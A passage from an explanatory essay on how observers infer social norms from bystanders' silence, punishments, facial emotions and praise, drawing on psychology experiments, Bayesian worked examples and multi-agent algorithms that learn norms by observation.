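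People can also pick up a new way of reacting without changing their minds about the violation. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested this online with 314 people in Quebec, 93% of them women. Participants read about violations such as swearing at a daycare centre and chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them or make a derogatory remark. They chose to do nothing 73% of the time. The options did not include a polite request, which some participants might have preferred.

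Participants then guessed how earlier participants had reacted to 22 new violations and saw the real answers. The researchers had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 were the same punishment and only three were to do nothing. Afterwards, participants answered the original questions again.

Participants became somewhat more likely to choose the punishment they had seen. Among those who had seen mostly gossip, for instance, the estimated probability that a typical participant would gossip about a typical violation rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. The increases for avoidance and derogatory remarks were smaller. Overall, participants' ratings of how inappropriate the violations were did not change.

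An observer who had only counted reactions would have concluded that the group was becoming less tolerant of these violations, when it had mainly become more willing to punish them. A group could presumably also react less often without becoming more tolerant. Désilets and colleagues did not test this, because all their participants saw mostly punishment.

### Counting silent bystanders

As with corrections, the traveller can multiply the likelihood ratios of several silences only if the bystanders' reasons for silence are independent. If they are, three silent bystanders seem to be much better evidence than one. In the first cafeteria, each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.56, so three independent silences multiply the odds by about 0.17 and lower the traveller's estimate from 0.43 to 0.11.

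Bystanders' reactions are often not independent. Suppose a bystander who decides alone stays silent with probability 0.5 if there is a norm and 0.9 if there isn't. After the first silence, each further bystander has a 60% chance of copying it, whether or not there is a norm, and otherwise decides alone. The second bystander is then silent with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 with a norm and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 without one. The second silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.96, or about 0.83, which makes it much weaker evidence against a norm than the first, whose ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

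Silences can also be connected when bystanders don't copy each other. A traveller who has just arrived in a country may not know whether people there often or rarely correct strangers. If the traveller thinks the two are equally likely, each silence is partly evidence that people there are reticent, which makes the next silence less surprising. The last row of the table gives the estimates for this traveller.

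| | One silence | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bystander decides alone | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Later bystanders follow 60% of the time | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Later bystanders always follow | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Each decides alone, but the traveller doesn't know the country | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With 60% copying, it would take eight silent diners to bring the estimate as low as three independent ones do.

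Chekroun and Brauer's lift study gives a rough idea of how much real silences depend on each other. All three people stayed silent in 41% of the groups, compared with the 19% expected if they had acted independently. Suppose that where graffiti is acceptable, each person would still object one time in ten, independently of the others, so that all three would be silent 73% of the time. Three silences in the lift should then lower the estimated probability of a norm against graffiti from 0.43 to 0.30, while one silence from a person alone there should lower it to 0.32. On these assumptions, the second and third silent passengers barely change the estimate.

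In the park, unlike in the shopping centre lift, people reacted about as often in groups as they did alone, so an observer could treat each person's silence as roughly independent of the others'. Silence from three people in a park they care about is therefore much better evidence that littering is acceptable than silence from three people in the lift is that graffiti is acceptable.

### When everyone misreads everyone else

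Silent bystanders also observe one another, and if each misreads the others, the result can be pluralistic ignorance. The Oregon landlords overestimated how many others held a norm, but people can also underestimate this, when most privately accept a norm and think that others do not.

Suppose ten regulars at a cafeteria all think that people should return their trays, and each starts out 90% sure that the others share this norm. They are shy, and correct a stranger only one time in ten. One day a visitor leaves a tray behind and nobody says anything. Each regular knows they stayed silent out of shyness, but assumes that each of the other nine would speak up half the time if they cared.

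If we ignore the evidence from the abandoned tray itself, nine silences, each with a ratio of 0.56, lower each regular's estimate from 0.90 to 0.04. If the regulars had known how reluctant the others were to speak up, they would have used a ratio of 0.91 and ended up at 0.79. Their estimates would also have been higher than 0.04 if they had realized that some of the silences depended on each other.

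The mistake can then sustain itself, because a regular who thinks nobody else cares will expect a correction to be unwelcome and will be even less likely to make one next time. Consistent with this, *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* reports that in most studies, people were more willing to intervene if they believed their peers would approve or intervene themselves.

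People interviewed about workplace bullying describe bystanders who hid their disapproval or stayed silent because others did. In *Factors influencing the behavior of bystanders to workplace bullying in healthcare*, a physiotherapist who had been a newcomer said, "nobody says anything, so I didn't say anything either", and felt bad about it. Others in the study described colleagues who sympathized in private but were silent in staff meetings. A manager in *Workplace Bullying as Experienced by Managers and How They Cope* remembered colleagues who watched the mistreatment in silence and called it "terribly unfair" after the meeting.

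A newcomer at either meeting could easily have concluded that the workplace tolerated bullying. But interviews can't show how often newcomers draw that conclusion, and the colleagues who spoke up afterwards may have been a minority. To show that silence causes pluralistic ignorance, a study would have to measure what the silent people believed, what they thought the others believed, and how both changed after nobody objected. None of the bystander experiments described so far measured all three.

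If silence misleads people this way, even a small show of agreement could help. Participants in Tirion and colleagues' experiments thought the norm was stronger when bystanders supported the confronter. If a regular nods when somebody mentions the tray, the others have a reason to doubt that only they care about it.

### What an observer should check

An observer should first check whether the bystander saw the violation. If there is an even chance that a diner was looking at their phone, their lack of reaction lowers the traveller's estimate from 0.43 to 0.37, rather than to the 0.29 that would apply if the diner had certainly seen it. Brauer and Chekroun discarded every trial in which there was more than slight doubt that the bystander had noticed. In three of the five settings, a second researcher was there to check.

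The meaning of silence also depends on whether the bystander could have spoken safely. Employees at a Swedish university, interviewed for *Navigating the unspoken*, said they would be more hesitant to respond to sexual harassment if the perpetrator outranked them or if earlier helpers had faced a backlash. Douglas and colleagues note that the same objection also has worse consequences for some people than for others. For example, women who call out sexist comments receive less favourable evaluations than men who do.

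Suppose the person who abandons the tray is the bystander's boss, and the bystander would object with probability 0.05 if there were a norm and 0.01 if there weren't. The bystander's silence then lowers the traveller's estimate that the norm exists only to 0.42. Silence from the boss's own superior at the next table would be stronger evidence against the norm.

The strength of silence as evidence also depends on whether the bystander was the right person to object. People may leave a violation to whoever owns the place, works there or has the most power, and Douglas and colleagues report that others expect the more powerful bystander to act. A visitor who says nothing about litter in an apartment building therefore gives little evidence about a norm. A resident's silence is stronger evidence, since 79% of the people in Brauer and Chekroun's entrance hall reacted. If a resident would react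 with probability 0.79 where there is a norm and 0.1 where there isn't, one silence lowers the estimated probability of a norm from 0.43 to 0.15. Residents might object more often than that even without a norm, because they live there, which would make their silence weaker evidence against one. If they would object with probability 0.3 without a norm, the estimate falls only to 0.18.

Finally, the bystander may have reacted without the observer noticing. The traveller should watch people's faces when the diner walks away from the tray. In a country where gossip is the accepted sanction, the traveller should also stay long enough to hear what people say after the diner has gone.

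## How the corrector's motives and manner change the inference

If the traveller learns that the person who scolded the diner is the diner's ex-husband, the scolding has a second possible explanation, unrelated to trays. Other bystanders may enjoy bossing people around or stand to gain from a correction, and a stranger usually can't tell. The traveller therefore has to infer from the same scolding both whether people here expect each other to return trays and what kind of person is doing the scolding. Psychologists call this joint inference.

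The best evidence on this question comes from studies of people in authority. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) ran three experiments with 1,254 American adults and registered their predictions before collecting data. Participants read about imaginary societies in which someone with authority could punish an unfamiliar act. They treated each punishment as evidence about both the act and the authority, and their conclusions about one depended on what they already believed about the other.

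### Working backwards from a punishment

The explanation for this is that observers have a rough theory of how authorities choose punishments, and reason backwards from the choice. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, an earlier paper with the same main title, wrote the theory as a formula for how much an authority values a response *p*:

U(p) = α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_target × U_target(p)

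U_target is the harm to the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. α_target is how the authority feels about that person. It is positive if the authority wants to spare them and negative if the authority wants to hurt them. U_justice is highest when the punishment fits the act and lower when it is too lenient or too harsh. α_justice is how much the authority cares about that fit, and α₀ is a constant. The 2025 version adds a third term for what the authority personally gains or loses by punishing.

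The authority then chooses by a "softmax" rule:

P(p | wrongness, α) ∝ exp(β × U(p))

This means authorities usually choose the response they value most, and a larger β makes them do so more often. (Both papers also use β for the size of an experimental effect, which is unrelated.) The observer uses the probability of each response in Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the act and the authority's motives together.

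In an invented example, an act is either harmless or serious, and the authority can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly. Doing nothing fits a harmless act and a harsh punishment fits a serious one. Each step away from the fitting response lowers U_justice by 1, each step up in harshness lowers U_target by 1, and α₀ and β are both 1. A fair authority cares only about justice (α_justice = 1, α_target = 0), while a hostile one only wants to hurt the person (α_justice = 0, α_target = −1).

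| | Does nothing | Punishes mildly | Punishes harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair authority, serious act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Fair authority, harmless act | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hostile authority, either act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A harsh punishment is unlikely only if the authority is fair and the act is harmless. An observer who sees one should therefore become less confident that both are true, but can do so by doubting either the authority's fairness or the act's harmlessness. The following example compares three observers with different starting beliefs.

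| | Act is serious: before | After | Authority is fair: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority, unsure about the act | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Thinks the act harmless, unsure about the authority | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Thinks the act serious, unsure about the authority | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Although both observers saw the same thing, the first learns mostly about the act and the second mostly about the authority. If the authority does nothing, that may be because the act was not serious or because the authority favours the person who did it. An observer who is 90% sure the act was serious, and who thinks the authority is equally likely to be fair or to be protecting a friend, would lower their probability that the authority is fair from 0.50 to 0.18.

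### Fair and unfair authorities

The 2023 study tested this reasoning with 100 American adults and five invented societies. Participants read one story about each society, in which an authority caught somebody doing something unfamiliar. In two of the stories, they learned whether the authority was motivated by justice but nothing about the act. In the other three, they learned that the act was harmless, somewhat wrong or very harmful, but nothing about the authority. They gave their opinions before learning how the authority responded, and again for each of the three possible responses.

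Across all five stories, participants rated punished acts 0.76 points more wrong than unpunished ones on a seven-point scale. When they believed the authority was legitimate, the gap was 1.69 points, and harsh punishment raised the ratings 0.93 points more than mild punishment did. When the authority didn't care about justice, the gap was about 0.8 points, and participants were much more likely to answer "I don't know" about the act.

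Participants who had trusted the authority more beforehand raised their ratings of wrongness more after harsh punishment and lowered them more after inaction. Under Bayes' rule, if one possible response would raise a belief, another must lower it.

When participants already knew that the act was very harmful, they rated authorities who punished it 2.4 points higher on caring about justice than authorities who did not. Inaction badly damaged an authority's reputation, while punishment improved it only slightly. When the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority look 1.15 points less just.

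The 2025 experiments found the same pattern with more people, though the main effect was smaller. Punishment by a just authority raised judged wrongness by 1.28 points relative to inaction, compared with 1.69 in the earlier study.

Radkani and colleagues also tested their model more severely than Tan and Ong could test theirs. They fixed the model's settings using their first experiment, then predicted how beliefs would change in the other two, which put authorities in new situations. For judged wrongness, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the average changes, compared with 0.70 for a simple rule based on how much the punishment hurt. These correlations cover 270 averages, while Tan and Ong had eight for each story.

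As in Tan and Ong's experiment, though, participants considered the possible reactions side by side, which probably made inaction more noticeable.

### Friends, rivals and people who profit

A correction from the diner's best friend should be better evidence of a norm than one from an ex-husband, because friends have a reason to overlook a violation. The second 2025 experiment tested this with 535 people by making the authority an ally or a competitor of the person caught. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished or a competitor did nothing. The difference was clear when they had no other information about the authority, and borderline (p = 0.057) when they already believed the authority was just.

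The third experiment, with 361 people, varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. Participants saw authorities who lost by punishing as less selfish and more concerned with justice. Whether the authority gained or lost made no difference to how wrong participants thought the act was, but this was a weak test because they already knew whether the act was wrong.

*Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) fills part of that gap with an economic experiment that directly measured beliefs about norms among 883 people in Britain. One player chose between a project that paid all three players £8 and one that paid two of them £12 and the third £6. Before the choice, another player could attach a £2 fee to the unequal project. The fee reduced the payoff of each of the two players who benefited from that project. In one version, the player who set the fee was the one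 who would receive £6. In the other, an uninvolved third player would receive the £6, and the fee also reduced the fee-setter's own payoff.

The chooser faced the same payoffs in both versions, but a self-serving fee made the selfish choice seem less socially unacceptable than no fee did, while a fee that protected somebody else did not have this effect. More of the choosers who would otherwise have shared switched to the selfish project when the fee was self-serving. The fee applied before anyone had done anything wrong, so it is more like a posted rule than a correction, but suspicion of a scolding bystander could plausibly have the same effect.

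People have good reason to be suspicious of punishers who profit. Xiao and Tan (2014), in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, let third parties punish a player after seeing whether that player had lied. Most of those who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the player had lied. A punishment that is about as likely with or without a lie has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an observer can reasonably ignore it.

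### How the same punishment can divide people

If observers interpret a punishment through what they already believe, seeing more punishments may not make their beliefs more alike. In the invented example, the second and third observers both start unsure whether the authority is fair. Their estimates of fairness are 0.18 and 0.48 after one harsh punishment, and 0.09 and 0.47 after four.

Radkani and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment with 165 people. Everyone read that an authority called Paji caught a different person "daxing" on each of four days and took away all of that person's "jats". One group had learned beforehand that daxing was harmful. A second group knew nothing about daxing but believed that Paji cared about justice. By the fourth day, these two groups agreed almost completely that daxing was wrong, and broadly agreed that Paji was just.

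A third group had learned that daxing was harmless. After four punishments, they still rated it 2 points less wrong than the first group did. Both groups had started out unsure about Paji, the authority, but their disagreement about daxing led them to differ by 1.7 points on how much Paji cared about justice.

The prediction that people who start with different views of an authority will grow further apart comes from simulations. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes tended to see the authority as more just, and the act as more wrong, before any punishment. When the researchers used the model to simulate several harsh punishments of a somewhat wrong act, the differences between high and low scorers persisted or grew. This seems plausible, but no participant went through such a sequence.

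Punishment also never backfired so fully in these experiments that it convinced people the act was right. The current model can't capture that effect because it doesn't include observers who think the authority likes to suppress good behaviour. For example, a dissident who sees the secret police arrest somebody for handing out leaflets might well think better of leafleting.

### From authorities to bystanders

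The same logic should apply in the cafeteria, because it doesn't depend on the corrector holding an official position. An observer who suspects a bystander of spite, favouritism or self-interest should learn less about the norm from what the bystander does.

The conclusions people draw from an authority's inaction probably carry over much less well to bystanders. Responding to misconduct is an authority's job, so doing nothing is a decision that others can hold against them. Ordinary bystanders usually say nothing, and people in many countries think that is proper.

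In the stories used in the first two of the 2025 experiments, neither punishing nor doing nothing had any direct consequences for the authority, either. A bystander who corrects a diner in a cafeteria risks an argument. The risk is greater if the diner suspects a hidden motive, since Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis found in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* that such suspicions lead people to retaliate.

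Suppose the fair authority in the invented example is now a fair-minded bystander who loses 2 units of value by reacting, whether mildly or harshly. The likelihood ratio for doing nothing, comparing a serious act with a harmless one, rises from 0.14 to 0.45, so silence is much weaker evidence that the act is harmless. The ratio for reacting rises from 2.7 to 9.1, so a reaction from this bystander is stronger evidence that the act is serious than a reaction from an authority who loses nothing by reacting.

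An audience makes a correction harder to interpret, because some people speak up to look good. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) reviews experiments in which people punished selfish strangers more often, at their own expense, when a future partner was watching. A bystander who scolds the diner to impress a date may not care about abandoned trays. But the scolding is still some evidence of a norm, because it suggests the bystander expects the date to disapprove of them.

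These studies also measured judgments of wrongness, which can differ from beliefs about whether a norm exists. Participants rated how morally wrong the act was "in this society", which some may have taken as a question about local opinion and others as a question about right and wrong. Pupils who think their teacher is a tyrant, for example, may see nothing wrong with chewing gum and still know that the class has a rule against it. On definitions that make sanctions part of a norm, regular punishment by a tyrant could even help create one. An observer who thinks an authority is unjust should therefore discount the punishment heavily as evidence of wrongness, but perhaps less heavily as evidence of a norm.

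By contrast, a lone bystander's sincere disapproval is good evidence of what that bystander thinks is wrong, but the traveller still has to work out whether anyone else agrees.

### Corrections that do no harm

Polite requests are a problem for the formula, which measures a response only by the harm and burden it imposes. "Please take your tray back" does the diner almost no harm. A correction that did no harm would have the same value to the authority as doing nothing, so an observer who followed the formula would treat a polite request as if it were silence. But Tan and Ong's participants raised their estimate of the norm after just such a request. Radkani and colleagues leave reprimands to future work.

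Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, argue that people treat punishment as a way to send a message as well as to inflict harm. In the first of their four experiments, people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones. In the second, people sometimes preferred the harmless ones. In the third, people readily looked for the message in a punishment, and in the fourth, they expected learning to depend on how easy the message was to work out.

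Most of these findings concern what people *expect* punishment to achieve, so they don't show that observers learn as much from a polite request as from a harsh penalty. But they fit the cafeteria example well. A bystander who silently tips the diner's coffee onto the floor punishes the diner more harshly than one who points at the tray return, but leaves everybody less sure what the rule is.

A gentle manner could also protect the corrector's reputation. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises punishers to appear to care about the long-term good of the person they punish and to have kept the punishment in proportion. Otherwise, observers may conclude that the punisher is a bully.

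### Angry and sad faces

Bystanders often react silently, and the traveller then has to judge from their faces alone. Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues (2013), in *Emotions as signals of normative conduct*, tested what people can learn this way. Participants saw three photos of four people at an invented tea ceremony. In the first two, one person and then another drank tea the same way while the rest watched with neutral faces. In the third, someone drank it differently, and the others looked angry, sad or neutral. Participants then said how a newcomer who wanted to follow the "spirit of the group" would behave.

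In *The Use of Emotions to Infer Norms and Standards* (Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess, 2019), 26 of the 41 participants who saw angry faces (63%) correctly worked out the norm, compared with 11 of the 38 who saw sad faces (29%) and 10 of the 39 who saw neutral ones (26%). Because the groups were small, the true advantage of anger over sadness could be anywhere from about 14 to 55 percentage points.

Observers again reason backwards, from the reaction to its cause. People get sad when something bad happens, whatever caused it, but they tend to get angry when somebody has done something they shouldn't have. An observer who knows this can infer a violation more easily from an angry face than from a sad one.

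Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, repeated the experiment with 1,135 people in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States. They also asked participants how far the group saw the last person's behaviour as breaking a norm, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.8 for angry faces, 3.2 for sad ones and 2.2 for neutral ones. The more sadness participants saw in the faces, the more they suspected a violation, but they were no better at saying what the norm was.

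Greek participants thought a violation was about equally likely whether the group looked sad or angry. They were also the least likely to work out the norm (15% did, compared with 48% of Germans and about 30% of Israelis and Americans). The researchers recruited each country's participants differently, through a university laboratory, a student database, a Facebook page and a paid website, so some of these differences may have little to do with national culture. Within every country, though, people who saw more anger in the faces were more likely to work out the norm.

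Everybody at the tea ceremony belonged to the group and reacted alike. One angry face in a cafeteria is weaker evidence of a norm, particularly if the person looked angry before the violation. The type of negative emotion may also indicate the type of norm. *Emotions as guardians of group norms (2019)* links angry expressions to violations of people's rights and freedoms, and disgusted expressions to violations of purity.

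### When praise suggests that an act is optional

Unlike a scolding for leaving a tray, warm thanks for returning one can be evidence against a norm, because people rarely praise others for doing what everyone has to do. Suppose a bystander praises a diner for returning a tray with probability 0.02 if there is a norm and 0.1 if there isn't. After seeing the tray returned, the traveller puts the probability of a norm at 0.82. Hearing the praise lowers it to 0.47, below the 0.60 the traveller started with.

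People do seem to reason like this. In an online experiment, 1,146 people imagined visiting a foreign country where someone helps an elderly man with his bags, and a third person praises the helper, mentions the help without praising it, or says nothing. When the helper was somebody else, participants who read about praise estimated that 51% of people in that country would help, while those who read that the third person said nothing estimated 62%. The praise group also thought help was less expected (4.1 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and less required (3.3 against 3.7).

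The results were stronger in a second experiment, in which 580 people imagined being abroad, tipping a taxi driver 15%, and then overhearing a friend's wife comment on the tip.

| | Praise | No comment on the tip | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of people who tip at least 15% | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| How far people feel required to tip (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| How far people expect others to tip (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

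Blame made tipping seem more obligatory but no more common, so participants distinguished what people demand from what they do. Praise made tipping seem less obligatory and less common. But unlike returning a tray, tipping is a matter of degree, so a participant who heard that 15% was generous may have concluded that the norm was 10% rather than that there was no norm.

A smile may not have the same effect as praise. Hareli and colleagues describe a study in which people judged kind but odd behaviour, such as handing out roses to passers-by, as less unusual when a witness looked happy than when the witness looked awed or neutral. In another study, spectators' awe at a throw in an unfamiliar ball game led people to rate the player's performance highly, whichever side the spectators supported. Praise for returning a tray is probably closer to awe, since it suggests that the diner did more than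 people expect, while a brief smile could just mean that the diner behaved as they should.

Who receives the praise probably matters as well. Parents praise toddlers for saying "thank you" because they are teaching them to say it, and saying it is among the firmest norms in most cultures. A traveller who hears a father congratulate a four-year-old on returning a tray should probably become more confident that adults have to return theirs.

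## Algorithms that learn norms by watching behaviour and sanctions

Computer scientists were writing programs that learn norms by observation well before language models could discuss norms. They usually test these programs in a simulated society of "agents", simple programs that move around, eat and sometimes punish each other. They then add a new agent that starts without the rules and has to infer them. The programmer must specify what a scolding is evidence of, which a human newcomer could judge by common sense. Programmers have made quite different choices about this, particularly about how to treat violations that nobody punishes.

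### Searching backwards from a scolding

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, used sanctions as markers of norm violations. Their agents walk around a simulated park and eat, and some drop litter. A few agents punish littering by yelling or shaking their heads. The researchers assume that an observer can recognise a yell as a punishment but does not know what it is for. They admit that recognising a punishment is a hard problem in itself.

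When one agent scolds another, the observer looks up the last few things the offender did. In the researchers' example, the observer has seen ten scoldings and looks at the three events before each one.

| What the offender did | Share of the ten scoldings |
|---|---|
| Ate | 100% |
| Littered | 100% |
| Ate, then littered | 100% |
| Littered, then ate | 50% |
| Moved | 40% |

An observer who requires at least 50% removes "moving" from the list and keeps the rest as candidates. Eating stays on the list, even though nobody in this park minds it, because agents tend to litter after a meal.

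The algorithm can't rule out a ban on eating because it only uses what happened before a scolding. It could do so if it also counted the meals that nobody scolded. Suppose twenty agents eat without littering and none are scolded. If eating were banned and punishers scolded a quarter of violations, the chance of this happening would be about 0.3%.

Savarimuthu and colleagues have the observer ask another agent about each candidate norm instead. They don't let it ask for all the rules on arrival, because the list could be long and a stranger could lie. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of whom punished littering, every agent had learned the norm by round 91 when they could ask only the punishers, and by round 7 when they could ask anyone who already knew it. Much of the learning apparently came from asking, so we can infer less from these results about what an observer can learn from sanctions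 alone.

The four punishers act on what the researchers call personal norms, which other agents need not share. The algorithm does not distinguish a social norm from the personal preferences of a few agents, as Tan and Ong's models were built to do.

Agents also check periodically whether a norm still holds, and delete it if they no longer see any punishments. In one simulation, the last punisher left one of four parks around round 463, and by round 560 no agent there believed in either of the park's two norms. The agents were right to delete them if sanctions are part of what defines a norm. But punishments also stop when everybody obeys, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent in a clean park could delete the norm against littering and learn it again only when somebody yelled at a person for littering.

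### Finding what someone failed to do

Searching backwards from a sanction for the action that prompted it works badly for duties, because the offence is a failure to act. If a bystander scolds a diner who ate and left without returning a tray, the search produces possible bans on eating and on leaving.

The same group's 2010 method for learning duties also compares people who were punished with people who weren't. Suppose an observer sees ten diners scolded after they eat and leave. The observer then looks for diners who ate and left without being scolded, and checks what else they did. If there are ten of these, and all of them returned their trays but only four thanked the cook, returning the tray is the best candidate for the duty. Thanking the cook can't be compulsory, since six diners didn't do it and weren't scolded.

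This helps somewhat to interpret an unexplained frown at a departing diner, but not if everyone who returns a tray also pushes in their chair.

A more serious problem is that the method counts everyone who isn't scolded as an example of good behaviour. If ten more diners abandon their trays and nobody objects, only half of the unscolded diners will have returned their trays, and an observer who requires 80% to have done so will reject the correct norm.

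Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that an observer looking for both obligations and prohibitions should identify the obligations first. For example, once it knows that people are being scolded about trays, it has no reason to suspect that eating is banned.

### Weighing behaviour and sanctions together

An observer who relies on sanctions learns very little where almost everyone obeys. A 2013 method by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi looked instead for things that agents always do or always avoid, but violations caused errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) proposed combining the two kinds of evidence, and a longer paper with the same title (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gave the full method.

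The agents travel through a network of 35 points, and norms restrict their routes, for example by banning a point or requiring agents to pass through it. The observer is given each agent's destination and the possible routes. For every candidate norm, it tracks the odds that the norm exists versus there being no norms at all. It multiplies these odds by one likelihood ratio for the route and another for any sanctions.

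In an invented example, four equally convenient routes lead to a destination, and one goes through a market. Agents obey norms 99% of the time, as in the researchers' basic experiments. The ratios for the route are then:

| | Ban on the market | Duty to visit the market |
|---|---|---|
| Agent avoids the market | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| Agent goes through the market | 0.01 | 3.97 |

As with trays and litter, following the duty is better evidence of a norm than following the ban, because three of the four routes comply with the ban anyway.

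The ratio for sanctions depends on three probabilities. In the experiments, somebody sees a violation with probability 0.99, and punishes a violation they have seen with probability 0.99. At any step, there is also a 0.01 probability that somebody punishes the agent for a reason unrelated to norms. This gives

P(punishment | violation) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98

P(punishment | no violation) = 0.01

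A punishment just after an agent breaks the candidate norm therefore has a ratio of 98, and silence has a ratio of 0.02. If an agent walks through the market and somebody punishes it, the two ratios nearly cancel out (0.01 × 98 = 0.98), so the odds of a ban barely change. If nobody reacts, the odds fall by a factor of about 5,000.

Such a large drop makes sense only where bystanders react to almost every violation. If they react to only 13% of violations, the share who spoke up in Brauer and Chekroun's field experiments, silence has a ratio of 0.87 and a remark has a ratio of about 14.

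An observer who assumed near-perfect enforcement in such a place would grow more convinced, the longer it watched, that a real norm did not exist. Out of a hundred violations of the norm, about 14 would draw a remark and 86 would not. Each remark would multiply the observer's odds that the norm exists by 98, but each silence would divide them by 50, so the silences would far outweigh the remarks.

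Cranefield and colleagues' method can handle missed enforcement, but only if someone gives it realistic enforcement rates. The researchers set these rates in advance and used the same ones for everyone, so the method gives a stranger's silence as much weight as a police officer's.

In their simulations, they judged the method by the plans the learner would go on to make, and it did better than two others. After the learner had watched 20 journeys with a 30% chance of a violation, 67% of its plans obeyed the real norms, and it allowed itself 85% of the acceptable plans. The figures for Savarimuthu and colleagues' sanction-based approach were 5% and 1%, and both were zero for Oren and Meneguzzi's method.

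These gaps probably exaggerate the advantage. The simulated agents' behaviour largely matched the Bayesian learner's assumptions, and the researchers point out that they wrote the norms in the form their method uses.

It is also unclear how much the sanctions helped. When the chance of a violation was 30%, seeing sanctions led the learner to produce more compliant plans but also to reject acceptable plans more often. The 2016 paper nevertheless concludes that sanctions substantially reduced these rejections, as the 2015 paper had also reported.

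### Learning norms when nobody punishes

Oldenburg and Tan removed sanctions. Their agents live in a simulated orchard and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has a territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

The researchers call this kind of model a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act step by step, and their actions change the world and bring rewards. Oldenburg and Tan give each agent beliefs about which norms the others follow, and make it costly for an agent to break a norm it believes in:

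adjusted reward = ordinary reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of breaking it

The sum covers the norms that the action would break. An agent that is half sure of a norm loses half as much by breaking it as one that is certain of it. The agents' motivation to comply is internal and does not depend on enforcement.

A new agent updates its beliefs by watching the others:

new P(norm) ∝ old P(norm) × P(what the others did | norm)

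P(action | norm) ∝ exp(value of the action if the norm exists)

Suppose an agent stands next to an apple in somebody else's territory and can take it or walk on. This example ignores the future and the small penalty for moving. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the agent takes it with probability 0.73. If a norm forbids taking it and breaking the norm subtracts 1, both options are worth 0 and the probability falls to 0.5. The likelihood ratio for the norm's existence is therefore 0.5 / 0.27, or 1.86, if the agent walks on and 0.5 / 0.73, or 0.68, if it takes the apple.

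The evidence for the norm is that agents pass up something they would otherwise want.

The learner considered 68 possible norms (31 bans and 37 duties), ranging from the sensible, such as cleaning the river when it gets too dirty, to the absurd, such as not moving while facing north. It gave each a starting probability of 0.05 and adopted a norm once its probability reached 0.95. In the simplified example, reaching that threshold would take ten agents walking past an apple.

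A learner with a fixed list of candidate norms can't discover one that isn't on it. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, a 2021 follow-up to the Bayesian method, instead draws candidates from a grammar that can generate many possible norms. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply likely candidates in plain English.

### Why the learner believed in too many norms

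In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. When these agents followed five norms, the averages over 13 runs were:

| Steps watched | 75 | 150 | 225 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the real norms that the learner found (recall) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Share of its adopted norms that were real (precision) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms but had adopted roughly 13, so about nine were false. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms. The learner seems to adopt a similar number of false norms whether there are many real ones or few.

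Some of these came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner often concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had a chance to break such a rule.

If nobody has an opportunity to break a ban, the lack of violations should not count as evidence that the ban exists. The false ban may have gained support anyway because the agents plan ahead. If they were not allowed to move when the river was filthy, they would have a good reason to keep it clean, so their cleaning fits the false ban as well as the real duty.

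Other false norms were close variants of a true one. The list has seven versions of the cleaner's duty to clean the river, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. An agent that always cleans at 30% also satisfies the other six. The learner updates each norm as if it were the only one, so good evidence for the 30% version doesn't count against the rest. Its precision would be higher if the scoring ignored such duplicates.

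The learner also failed to detect a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay cleaners in apples. Its estimated probability that this duty existed averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, a farmer had to chase a cleaner around the orchard, and often failed. The learner tended to treat these failures as evidence that there was no duty. A human who saw the attempts would probably have guessed that the farmer owed the cleaner something.

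### Why bans survived and duties faded

Oldenburg and Tan then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers who knew none of the norms. Each simulation had six agents at a time, two in each role, and lasted about three generations. Three of the first six agents knew the norms at the start.

A ban on overpicking apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not spread reliably even when they lived for 600. This surprised the researchers, because the learner in the earlier test had picked up most duties within 300 steps.

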